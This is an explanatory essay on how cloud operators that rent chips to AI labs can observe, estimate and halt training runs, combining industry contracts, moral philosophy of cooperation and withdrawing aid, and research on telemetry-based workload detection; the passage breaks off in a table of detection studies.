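# Cloud operators' ability to observe and halt AI training runs, and the responsibility it brings

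## What cloud operators supply to AI labs, and why they are singled out

A cloud operator runs clusters of computers and rents them to customers, including AI labs, the companies that train AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. If one of these labs trained a dangerous model, such as one that gave real help to someone building a biological weapon or one that its makers could not control, the lab would be responsible first. Among the lab's suppliers, the cloud operator is the obvious candidate for the most responsibility, because it would have known who the customer was and roughly how much computing the customer was using,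 and could have switched the machines off.

The other suppliers are upstream of the cloud operators. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the companies that design the chips. An operator buys the chips in very large numbers, houses them with power and cooling, and rents the computing capacity to the lab.

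*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud operators should carry both legal obligations and ethical responsibilities for AI development. Computing hardware is physical, so an outsider can detect it, count it and deny it to someone, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Few operators are large enough to matter, each typically serves several labs, and operators can identify the few customers worth a closer look by how much computing they use. The paper compares operators with banks and airlines, which already have to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. It also suggests that regulating through operators could be more precise than export controls on chips, because an operator can adjust one customer's access at any time.

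### Training runs, clusters and checkpoints

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In the basic form of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures how far off the prediction was, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. A training run repeats this step an enormous number of times, often for weeks or months. Other runs improve an existing model, for instance by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well.

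No single chip could train a large model in a useful time, so labs spread the work over a cluster of thousands of chips, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. In a simple arrangement, each chip handles a share of the data, and the chips pool their corrections to the model's weights before any of them takes the next step. This is why the chips in a big run usually sit close together, and why one broken part can hold up the rest. The lab's software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else the run needs to continue. After a failure, engineers reload the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

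Checkpoints also limit the effect of a deliberate halt. The lab loses the operator's machines, but if it has a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere, it can resume on any cluster that is large enough and compatible with its software.

Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. It uses the same sorts of chips as training, often in the same buildings, so a large rented cluster may not be used for training. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and half to inference. Anthropic spends a much larger share on research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before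 selling shares to the public.) An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### One large order, from planning to renewal

In November 2026 TensorWave, a Las Vegas operator that runs only AMD hardware, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years. The industry measures clusters by the electrical power they need. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet came to about 600 megawatts at the end of 2024.

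Cloud operators start planning a data center long before anyone trains a model in it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest ones go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, which is very fast for construction on this scale. TensorWave is designing its sites around AMD's Helios racks, which join many chips into a single system, and OpenAI will be the only tenant. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. TensorWave therefore already knows the customer, the chip and the size of the machine, months before OpenAI could start a run on it.

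That order has not progressed further yet, but CoreWeave, a New Jersey operator, has been through the later stages with the same customer, OpenAI. Under their *Master Services Agreement*, an order form fixes the amount and type of reserved computing, and OpenAI then has exclusive use of it. CoreWeave provides "bare metal", which means whole physical machines that run the customer's own software, and it may not change the agreed technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent. It also has very little freedom to look at OpenAI's data or to suspend the service. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier. The term starts either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity.

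The hardware arrives in batches. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a current Anthropic order of Google-designed chips for which lenders are releasing the money in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Once a batch is running, the lab's engineers can work on it remotely while people on site maintain it. At CoreWeave, the people on site do hands-on repairs to the servers and the network, through a ticketing process that CoreWeave and its customer agree on. Parts fail often in a cluster of this size, so an operator hears about faults from its customer or its own alarms throughout a long run.

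In 2025, OpenAI placed three orders with CoreWeave, worth up to $11.9 billion in March, up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. CoreWeave (2025) announced the third as an agreement "to power the training of its most advanced next-generation models". The announcement is promotional, but it shows that CoreWeave's managers knew they were selling capacity for frontier training, even if they did not know what the resulting models would be able to do. Over those seven months, each order gave them an opportunity to consider whether they wanted OpenAI as a customer.

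### Hyperscalers, neoclouds, landlords and labs that host themselves

CoreWeave, TensorWave, Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, operators whose main business is renting AI chips. Nscale and Lambda both have contracts with Anthropic. A neocloud can depend heavily on a few labs. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's contracted revenue, though by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%.

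Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are much larger and sell many services besides AI computing, including storage and databases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that all three have invested in the company, rent computing to it, buy its models and compete with it. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that anyone at Amazon is studying Anthropic's usage, but it is a lab's statement in a legal document that its operators are in a position to learn things about it.

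A data center landlord supplies less than a cloud operator. In August 2026, OpenAI took a twenty-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A landlord that provides only the building, power and cooling, for machines the tenant owns or leases from another company, can see how much electricity the tenant draws and could presumably cut it off. But it has no account on the machines and no billing record of chip-hours.

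Some arrangements divide the operator's role among several companies. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's new Google-designed chips, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the buildings and provides Anthropic with space and operating services. Another company exists only to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic. Fluidstack comes closest to being the operator, but it owns neither the chips nor the buildings, and it is not obvious who at such a site would both notice a worrying run and have the authority to end it. Anthropic is moving further in this direction. Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, it has begun leasing capacity in data centers that partners will find, power and manage, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

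Some labs, including Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, belong to companies with their own data centers, so no outside operator can refuse to serve them. Heim and colleagues would place the same duties on the part of the company that runs the machines, so that a firm could not escape them by calling its usage internal. It is uncertain whether one department would halt another's flagship project.

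The table shows the position of the five labs in late 2026. The capacities are Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. These estimates are rough, and the figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

| Lab | Capacity used, December 2025 | Where the computing comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; TensorWave from 2027; the Ohio campus from 2028 |
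| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own data centers |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; Fluidstack sites with leased chips |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Its own data centers, and some rented from CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX's own Colossus sites |

One company can be an AI lab, a cloud operator and a competitor of its own tenant. Meta owns enormous data centers but has also signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* as a customer. A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), shows that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in the same month that it agreed to rent capacity there to Anthropic. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026).

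### Two senses of responsibility, and the argument

"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame for what has already happened, or that they have a duty to do something now. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription in good faith deserves no blame, but if she later learns of the forgery, she has to refuse a refill. Conversely, a chip designer that sold to a buyer it had good reason to distrust may deserve blame for the sale, yet have nothing left to do about it because the chips are gone.

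With that distinction in hand, the argument for singling out operators runs as follows.

1. Operators know of the training run: whose it is, and roughly how large.
2. Operators can stop it.
3. Upstream firms can do neither.
4. Responsibility follows knowledge and the power to prevent harm more than it follows being indispensable.
5. Therefore operators are the most responsible of a lab's suppliers.

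The conclusion supports a duty to act better than it supports blame. An operator's knowledge of a training run and its ability to halt it matter while there is still something to prevent. Blame applies later, if the operator had a duty to act and did not.

Premise 1 covers the existence and scale of a run but not whether the run is dangerous, which is what an operator would most need to know. Premise 2 is plainly true in the physical sense where one company controls the machines, but less clearly so where several companies share a site. Premise 3 needs some care, because upstream firms have recently formed closer ties to the labs. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the Ohio lease and no other tenant is found. Broadcom is backing most of the debt on Anthropic's new racks and can take over the lease on them if Anthropic defaults. These arrangements give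 Nvidia and Broadcom a financial stake that comes into play when somebody stops paying, but no way to halt a run by a customer that pays on time, so the premise mostly holds for them. Google designs chips, but it also rents them out and trains its own models, so it is an operator itself.

The moral conclusion depends mostly on premise 4. Someone who assigns responsibility to whoever is indispensable would look first at ASML, because there would be no frontier chips to rent without its machines. But ASML cannot tell one training run from another, and if it stopped selling machines, the chips already in data centers would keep working.

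The main objection to the argument is that operators are the easiest of these suppliers to replace. Anthropic buys computing from at least six of them, and it has spent years on software that distributes its work among different makers' chips at different operators, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. No lab or chip factory can do the same for lithography machines. If one operator refuses a dangerous run and another accepts it, the run still goes ahead, somewhat later and in a different building, and the first operator has lost a customer while achieving very little. Premise 2 would then hold only for the operator's own machines, not for the run. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly a lab could find another cluster of the right size, and few clusters match the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses,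 had the computing power of about 690,000 H100s in March 2026, when it was the largest AI data center on Epoch's list.

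## Closeness to the harm, and supply that continues while the run lasts

People naturally think of the cloud operator as the supplier closest to a training run, and feel that the closest supplier bears the most responsibility. "Close" can mean at least four things. A supplier may be few causal steps away from the harm, act shortly before the effect, have a direct contract with the wrongdoer, or have access to information about what the wrongdoer is doing.

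In the usual arrangement, an operator such as CoreWeave is closer than a chip designer such as Nvidia in all four ways. Nvidia may sell a chip a year or more before a lab uses it in a training run, and several other companies make decisions in between. CoreWeave does the computing on its own machines during the run, under a contract with the lab, and has billing records and fault reports.

A different arrangement could separate them. If CoreWeave rented a cluster to a second operator, which then rented it to a lab, CoreWeave's machines would still do the computing, but CoreWeave would have no contract with the lab and might not know its name. If Nvidia sent engineers to help the lab speed up its training code, Nvidia might know more about the model than the operator does, even though it sold the chips long ago. At Lake Mariner, the company that owns the racks has a lease with Anthropic but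 probably doesn't know what the racks are computing.

Being close to the run is also different from being close to the harm. Someone might use a model to build a weapon two years after the lab trained it, when copies of the weights are on other machines and the operator's contract is over. The operator can act during training, but that may be long before any injury.

### Does closeness matter in itself?

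Catholic moral theologians have studied a version of this question for centuries, under the name "cooperation with evil". A classic example is a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to assault a woman. If the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, the cooperation is "formal" and always wrong. It is "material" if the helper assists freely and knowingly but does not intend the wrong, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*. Flannery's *Avoiding Illicit Cooperation with Evil* (2021) traces the standard version of this distinction to the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori, who sometimes accepted material cooperation, but not if it was too close, or "proximate", to the wrong.

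The National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* uses abortion, which the Church forbids, to illustrate the difference between remote and proximate cooperation. Someone who delivers telephone books cooperates only remotely if a reader uses one to arrange an abortion, and does nothing wrong. A nurse who works in the operating room cooperates proximately, which the article treats as impermissible. The Jesuit magazine America (2004) is more lenient, holding that a proportionate reason can justify even proximate material cooperation and that merely knowing about the wrongdoing does not make the cooperation formal.

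An operator that rented out machines for a reckless training run would normally be a proximate material cooperator, contributing closely to the harm without wanting anybody to get hurt. But it would want the run to succeed. If the recklessness of the run is itself wrong, and not only what somebody later does with the model, then an operator that knew of the recklessness and still encouraged the lab would come close to sharing the wrongful intention.

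The nurse is fewer causal steps from the act than the delivery worker, but she also knows which procedure she is assisting and can refuse to continue. The delivery worker knows nothing about anyone's calls and could prevent one only by withholding the telephone book. So the comparison does not show whether the nurse's closeness matters in itself or only because it gives her knowledge and control.

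Philosophers have long tried to separate these factors in debates about physical distance. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, whether the victim is a child drowning in a nearby pond or a refugee thousands of miles away. He granted that people may be better able to judge and provide what someone nearby needs, but thought modern communications had largely removed this advantage. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) again allowed that distance can affect how certain people are that their help will work, but said this depends on the circumstances.

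Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, used invented cases to test several kinds of nearness. In one, a driver refuses to take a wounded stranger to hospital because the blood would ruin the car's leather seats, and the man loses his leg. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF although a $100 donation would save more than thirty children. Most people Unger asked condemned the driver and excused the person who threw away the letter. Their judgments stayed the same when the wounded man was ten miles away and calling by radio, and when the dying children were just over the wall of a holiday compound. Unger concluded that people were reacting to how conspicuous the need was, and that conspicuousness had no moral weight. His evidence was informal (he asked students, colleagues and friends over the years), but the paired cases make it hard to believe that distance explains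 the reactions.

Unger also denied that it matters whether someone sees a need directly or learns of it secondhand, provided they are equally certain. If he is right, an operator with convincing evidence from a whistleblower at the lab has the same reason to act as one that found the evidence in its own records. Special access to information matters because of what the operator learns from it.

Frances Kamm, another philosopher, thinks that distance can matter. The University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* summarizes her view as follows. What is close matters more from a person's own perspective, and morality allows people to act from that perspective, but those who do so acquire strong duties to the people near them. This may be a good account of someone standing beside a pond, but it is much less convincing for a company whose managers, servers and customers may all be in different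 states. Kamm's *The new problem of distance in morality* (2004) is more useful for operators because it points out that a person can be near things other than the stranger who needs help. An operator is very near the machines, even though it is no nearer than anyone else to the people a dangerous model might hurt.

An operator's closeness to a dangerous run seems to matter mostly as a stand-in for knowledge and control. If two operators both know a run is dangerous and can stop it, but one rents to the lab directly and the other through a reseller, it would be odd to excuse the second because of the extra contract. Any operator could then reduce its responsibility by setting up a shell company. An operator that has no means of learning that a run is dangerous bears little responsibility, even if it is only one causal step away.

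One part of closeness does seem to matter separately. The servant holding the ladder is helping, which sets him apart from a passer-by who knows just as much and could knock the ladder over just as easily. A cloud operator also helps, and keeps helping for as long as the training run lasts.

### A completed sale and a continuing supply

Cloud operators differ most clearly from upstream firms in that they supply computing hour by hour, while a firm like Nvidia sells a chip once. The chips Nvidia has already sold would keep working if it went out of business, but if CoreWeave did, the training runs on its clusters would soon stop because nobody would replace failed parts or pay for the electricity.

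Continuing supply matters because suppliers often learn late that a run is dangerous. A chip designer that finds out after the sale can no longer refuse to sell. A cloud operator that finds out halfway through the run can still refuse to supply the rest. If it continues, it is helping knowingly, even though its earlier help was innocent.

An operator might reply that it is only failing to prevent harm. Many philosophers, and probably most other people, think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the operator is only a bystander who is able to halt the run, its own losses from a halt count for more, and its duty to act is weaker, than if it is contributing to the danger.

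Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate on doing and allowing harm, held that people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm when they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to step in (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). An operator that powers and repairs a cluster keeps a run going that would otherwise have stopped, so it seems to belong on the "doing" side. The fit is imperfect because the lab makes the decisions about the model, while the operator supplies the means. The operator therefore contributes to the harm, but less seriously than the lab does.

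### Withdrawing support

Jeff McMahan's work on life support gives a more exact test of whether switching off a cluster is ceasing to contribute to harm or intervening to prevent it. *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) examines cases in which someone removes a protection that is keeping another person alive. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has placed a net below. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the man die.

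For McMahan, whether removing a protection counts as doing harm or merely allowing it depends on whether the person removing it also provided it, whether it can continue without anything more from the provider, and whether it is already working. As Woollard states the rule in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, removing a protection counts as merely allowing harm if and only if the remover provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet in operation.

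McMahan was writing about taking help away from a victim, while an operator would be taking it away from a customer who might go on to create victims. His test can still classify what the operator does to the customer. The operator provides the computing and must constantly power, cool and repair it, so it is not self-sustaining. By McMahan's test, then, switching it off is ceasing to help the lab. If Nvidia could remotely disable chips it had sold outright, doing so would be more like the enemy taking away somebody else's net, because the chips belong to the buyer and need nothing more from Nvidia. A serious enough danger might justify disabling them, but that would need more justification than an operator's halt.

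To show that the judgment in the example doesn't depend on the enemy's malice, Woollard gives a version in which a private citizen moves a net to save his wife. This seems permissible if the net is his own and wrong if it belongs to the man who is falling, though the citizen's motive is the same in both cases. Woollard also points out that withdrawing help can require an action and still only allow harm, as when someone cancels a regular payment to a charity. So halting a run is not an attack on the customer merely because an engineer has to press something to do it.

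If a cloud operator that halts a training run is ceasing to help with it, then an operator that leaves the machines on is still helping, and it cannot claim to be a bystander if it knows of the danger.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu, 2005) rejects McMahan's classification. It argues that a person lets something happen only if it would also have happened had the person made no decision. On this account, doctors who remove a feeding tube cause a change that leads to death, even if the hospital owns the tube, while doctors who decline to replace an empty nutrition bag let the patient die. This implies that an operator who cuts the power causes the run to stop, and that one who leaves it on for another minute merely lets the run continue.

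Over a longer period, the same account leads to a different answer. If everyone at the operator stopped making decisions, broken parts would accumulate and the run would fail by itself. Keeping it going for weeks takes many decisions, and declining to make the next repair is much like declining to put up the next bag. So however we should describe a single minute, an operator that sustains a run for weeks is contributing to it. Persson and Savulescu would give the label little weight anyway, because they deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die.

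Persson and Savulescu's other criticism is harder to answer. McMahan counts support as continuing when it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider", even if the provider has nothing further to do. They suspect that he first decides who has a right to the resources, and only then whether the act is a killing. This matters for cloud computing because a lab that has reserved a cluster for five years has some right to it, as well as the operator.

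### A tool shop, a landlord and a power company

Three more familiar suppliers help to show how much work continuing supply does.

A shopkeeper sells a man a cutting torch, and a week later learns that he plans to use it on a bank's safe. She is no longer supplying him, but she can refuse to sell him gas for the torch, and she can call the police. Her reason to call seems stronger than a passer-by's, because the burglar would be using a tool she sold him. Philosophers have discussed a starker case, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jason Hanna argues that the poisoner must give the warning even if she could use the time to save five other people from drowning. The shopkeeper did nothing wrong when she sold the torch, so her duty is weaker, but the comparison suggests that a supplier's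 responsibility does not end with the sale. A chip designer that learned of a dangerous run would likewise have reason to warn somebody and to refuse the next order.

The landlord's case is closer to the operator's. He rents out a garage by the month and discovers, while repairing the roof, that the tenant is building a bomb. He is not to blame for the months before he knew, but if he says nothing and takes the next month's rent, he is knowingly giving the tenant somewhere to build it. He may not be entitled to lock the tenant out on a vague suspicion, but he would have to act once he had seen a half-built bomb. An operator supplies more than this landlord does, because a garage only shelters the work, whereas a cluster carries out the training itself. However, an operator would find it much harder to recognize danger from what it can observe of a customer's run than the landlord would from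 seeing a bomb.

A power company also supplies the garage continuously and could cut it off in seconds, but hardly anyone would blame it for the bomb. It doesn't know what is happening in the garage, and it has to serve thousands of customers without asking each of them what the electricity is for. So continuing supply is not enough to make a supplier responsible. If the police told the company about the bomb and asked it to cut off the garage, refusing would be hard to defend, even though the electricity is the same as it was the day before. A company that supplies a data center campus with a single large tenant is somewhat closer to the landlord's position, since it knows where the power is going and could cut it off without cutting off a town.

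Continuing supply matters because it lets a supplier act on what it learns. If an operator never learns anything about the danger, continuing supply makes little difference to how much it is to blame.

### The operator's promise

An operator may have promised the lab several years of computing. The lab has relied on the promise, perhaps by turning down other suppliers, and may have paid in advance. On this view, switching off the cluster is more like renting someone a net and pulling it away while they are using it than like a firefighter moving his own net.

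The objection weakens the argument from McMahan. If the lab has a right to the machines for now, a halt takes away something it is owed, so the operator needs a better reason than it would for declining a new customer, and a hunch would not be enough. But a promise to supply something does not oblige anyone to help with a grave wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates observes that a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend should not return them if the friend has since gone mad. The operator may owe the lab compensation, particularly if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken, but that does not settle whether it should keep the machines running. The operator also chose to make the promise, so if it signed a contract that does not let it halt a run in an emergency, it is partly responsible for that constraint.

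Reliance alone counts for less than the promise. Woollard discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead. The neighbor, who relied on him, freezes to death, but the man has allowed the death rather than killed him. Reliance does give the operator a duty to be careful about how it stops. It could let the lab save a checkpoint first, if there is time and if leaving the lab with a copy would not defeat the purpose of stopping. It should also avoid cutting off unrelated services on the same cluster that people outside the lab may depend on. With a saved checkpoint, the lab loses time and money but keeps its work, which is a far smaller loss than the man above the net faces.

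### Chip sellers that stay involved

Some chip sellers continue to help after delivery, so the contrast between a sale and a service is not sharp. Nvidia, for example, updates the software for its chips and sells technical support. If it helped a lab's engineers fix a training run that it knew to be dangerous, it would be contributing to the run at that moment, however long ago it sold the chips, and it should refuse.

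Refusing support would have a much smaller effect, though, because the installed software would keep working and engineers at the lab or the operator could probably handle many of the faults. In McMahan's terms, the chips are close to self-sustaining once the customer has them, unlike a rented cluster. Nvidia's duty would cover only the support it still gives, while an operator's covers all of the computing.

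Leasing is a more difficult case. The company that owns the racks at Lake Mariner may do nothing except collect rent, but McMahan would count it as a continuing provider because the racks are its property. Persson and Savulescu's criticism seems right here, since the company doesn't learn anything about a run just by owning the racks and may have no way to stop it. By contrast, a designer whose chips needed a new license from it every month would have to decide each month whether to keep supplying the customer. If it knew that the customer's run was dangerous, it would have the same reason as an operator to refuse.

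## What an operator can see of a customer's run

An operator can only act on what it learns during a run. It collects detailed measurements of its chips, network and power, which engineers call "telemetry", to bill customers and find faults. But it learns very little about the model the customer is training.

### From the bill to the network switches

The contract and the bill show an operator the customer's name, the hardware it has reserved and the hours it has used. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of six operators, including Amazon, CoreWeave and Lambda, and concluded that operators already collect all of this. A customer can give a false name or address but can hardly falsify the number of machines or hours, because the operator allocates the machines.

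The hardware order is also evidence of what the customer plans to do. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on one very fast network probably wants to train a large model. It could be planning inference instead, but inference can usually run on many smaller, largely independent groups of machines.

Once the machines are running, Nvidia's standard monitoring software reports how busy each chip is, its memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. Checking these once a second doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work. Training tends to keep chips steadily busy, while inference rises and falls with users' requests. Once-a-second readings can miss short bursts. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) also notes that the tools give little breakdown of power between a chip's processing, memory and network links. More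 detailed counters can record the operations a chip performs, but Heim and colleagues say that operators rarely collect these for an individual customer.

An operator can learn a lot about a large training run from network traffic, because the chips keep exchanging results. Network switches can record the sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes software that used these records to identify training jobs on a platform where the engineers knew which machines each customer had rented but not which machines were working together. The software groups any two chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs among 2,880 chips, and the people running the jobs confirmed the result.

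The software can also infer how a customer has divided a model among the chips. When chips hold successive parts of a model and pass intermediate results along, their messages are all about the same size. When chips hold copies of the model and pool their corrections, they send a large burst of messages of varying sizes at the end of each step. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, Jiang and colleagues correctly identified the type of every link. They also reconstructed when each training step began and ended, with an error below 0.3% in the job where they checked it. An operator with this software could therefore count a run's steps and notice when it stalls or resumes. All the test jobs were training jobs, so the results don't show whether the software could distinguish a training job from a large inference job.

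Power draw has a similar rhythm, because the chips in a training run work in step and their power use peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare at its peaks, while inference left about 21% because the machines did not all peak at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled training and inference on a shared pool of chips and found that mixing them evens out total demand. So a landlord who reads only the campus meter will usually learn less about a particular run than an operator who can measure each rack.

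If the lab also rents storage from the operator, the operator knows how much data the lab keeps there and could see when the lab writes to it. Large writes at regular intervals would be consistent with saving checkpoints. Operators also meter the data that leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so they might notice a large transfer that could be a checkpoint going to another site. That would be useful to know before halting a run, since a lab with a copy elsewhere can resume training.

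Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They report that operators often already collect these measurements and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. Six interviews from almost three years ago are thin evidence about a whole industry, but two systems from Alibaba's cloud business are consistent with them. *Evolution of Aegis* (2025) describes how the company modified the software that chips use to exchange data, so that it could locate faults during a run without changing the customer's code. *EROICA* (2026) describes a more detailed system, which records how the functions in a training program behave as they run. Alibaba has used it for a year and a half on clusters of about 100,000 chips. Engineers built both systems to keep training runs fast and reliable, so an operator can have them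 even if it isn't looking for danger.

### What stays hidden

The operator cannot tell from these measurements what the model is learning. The lab keeps its code, training data, model weights and test results to itself. If a lab trained two models of the same design and size, one on novels and one on virology papers, the telemetry could look almost identical.

Heim and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot currently verify such details without direct access to the customer's code or data. Part of the barrier is that operators promise not to look at customer data unless maintenance or the law requires it, and they typically audit their own employees' access to it. Customers also guard even fairly mundane technical details. Jiang and colleagues could not get the configurations of outside customers' jobs, which they needed to check their software's answers, so they tested it on their own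 company's jobs.

A model's capabilities are even harder for an operator to see, because nobody can determine them by inspecting the weights. Someone has to test the model, and even the lab may not know what a half-trained model can do until it does so.

### Estimating the size of a run

An operator can estimate the amount of computing in a run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

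Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization here means the share of that peak that the chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. (The "utilization" in Nvidia's monitoring software is different. It gives the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all.)

Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, running at 40% utilization for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

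100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The cluster in the example would pass that threshold in about three days and reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A 2023 US executive order required labs to report runs above 10^26 operations, until the government revoked the order in January 2025.

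The peak speed is uncertain. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for the same cluster, so they presumably assumed a slower chip or left a margin. A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it computes with. An H100 is rated for about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that labs have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. An operator that doesn't know which precision the customer is using could be wrong about the peak speed by a factor of two.

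The estimate covers all the work on the machines, so it is an upper bound on any one run. If the chips in the example spend half their time answering users' questions, training accounts for at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which the lab may divide among dozens of experiments. The figure of 3.1 × 10^26 is an upper bound only if the operator has guessed the utilization correctly. At 100% utilization, the upper bound would be 7.8 × 10^26.

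An operator can make this kind of estimate from its billing records. Heim and colleagues distinguish it from an estimate based on measurements such as operation counts, memory traffic or power. Measurements remove the need to guess utilization, but they don't show which operations belonged to which job. According to Ansari, billing records are usable now, while tamper-resistant operation counters inside the chips still need research and development.

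The ceiling also applies only to one operator's machines, so a customer could divide a run among several operators, each of which would see a smaller job. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), operators would find this hard to detect without sharing information, and newer training methods that need less communication between machines have made dividing a run more feasible. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators track the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that trains in stages at different operators still needs a very large cluster at each stage.

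### Telling training from inference

An operator could narrow its estimate if it knew which work was training. Workload classification means inferring this from telemetry, without reading the customer's code or data. This is possible because training involves more work than inference. Inference only runs data forward through the model to get an answer. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

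The 95% accuracy that policy papers often quote for this kind of software measures how well it tells one neural network design from another. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used a dataset of 3,430 jobs on a research cluster from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Tang and colleagues had used a minute of sensor readings to tell 26 designs apart, and got up to 93% right. Weiss and colleagues did better by summarizing each recording from start to finish. Every job in the dataset was a deep learning job, so neither study tested whether software can tell training from inference or from a weather simulation. Ansari nevertheless describes the 95% as accuracy in "identifying AI training". The test may also have been easier than it looks, because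 Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the recordings at random, which could put one chip's recording in the training data and another chip's recording of the same job in the test data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings every second from nine models of Nvidia chip while the chips ran AI training, inference, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to determine whether a chip was training AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also used random forests in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, but they measured the current with a probe clamped around the chip's power cables instead of using the chip's own readings.

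*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured current, but its software learned only what the customer's declared work looks like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything different.

| Study | Recordings | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | 3,430 deep learning jobs on one research cluster | Tell neural network designs apart | Over 95% accuracy |
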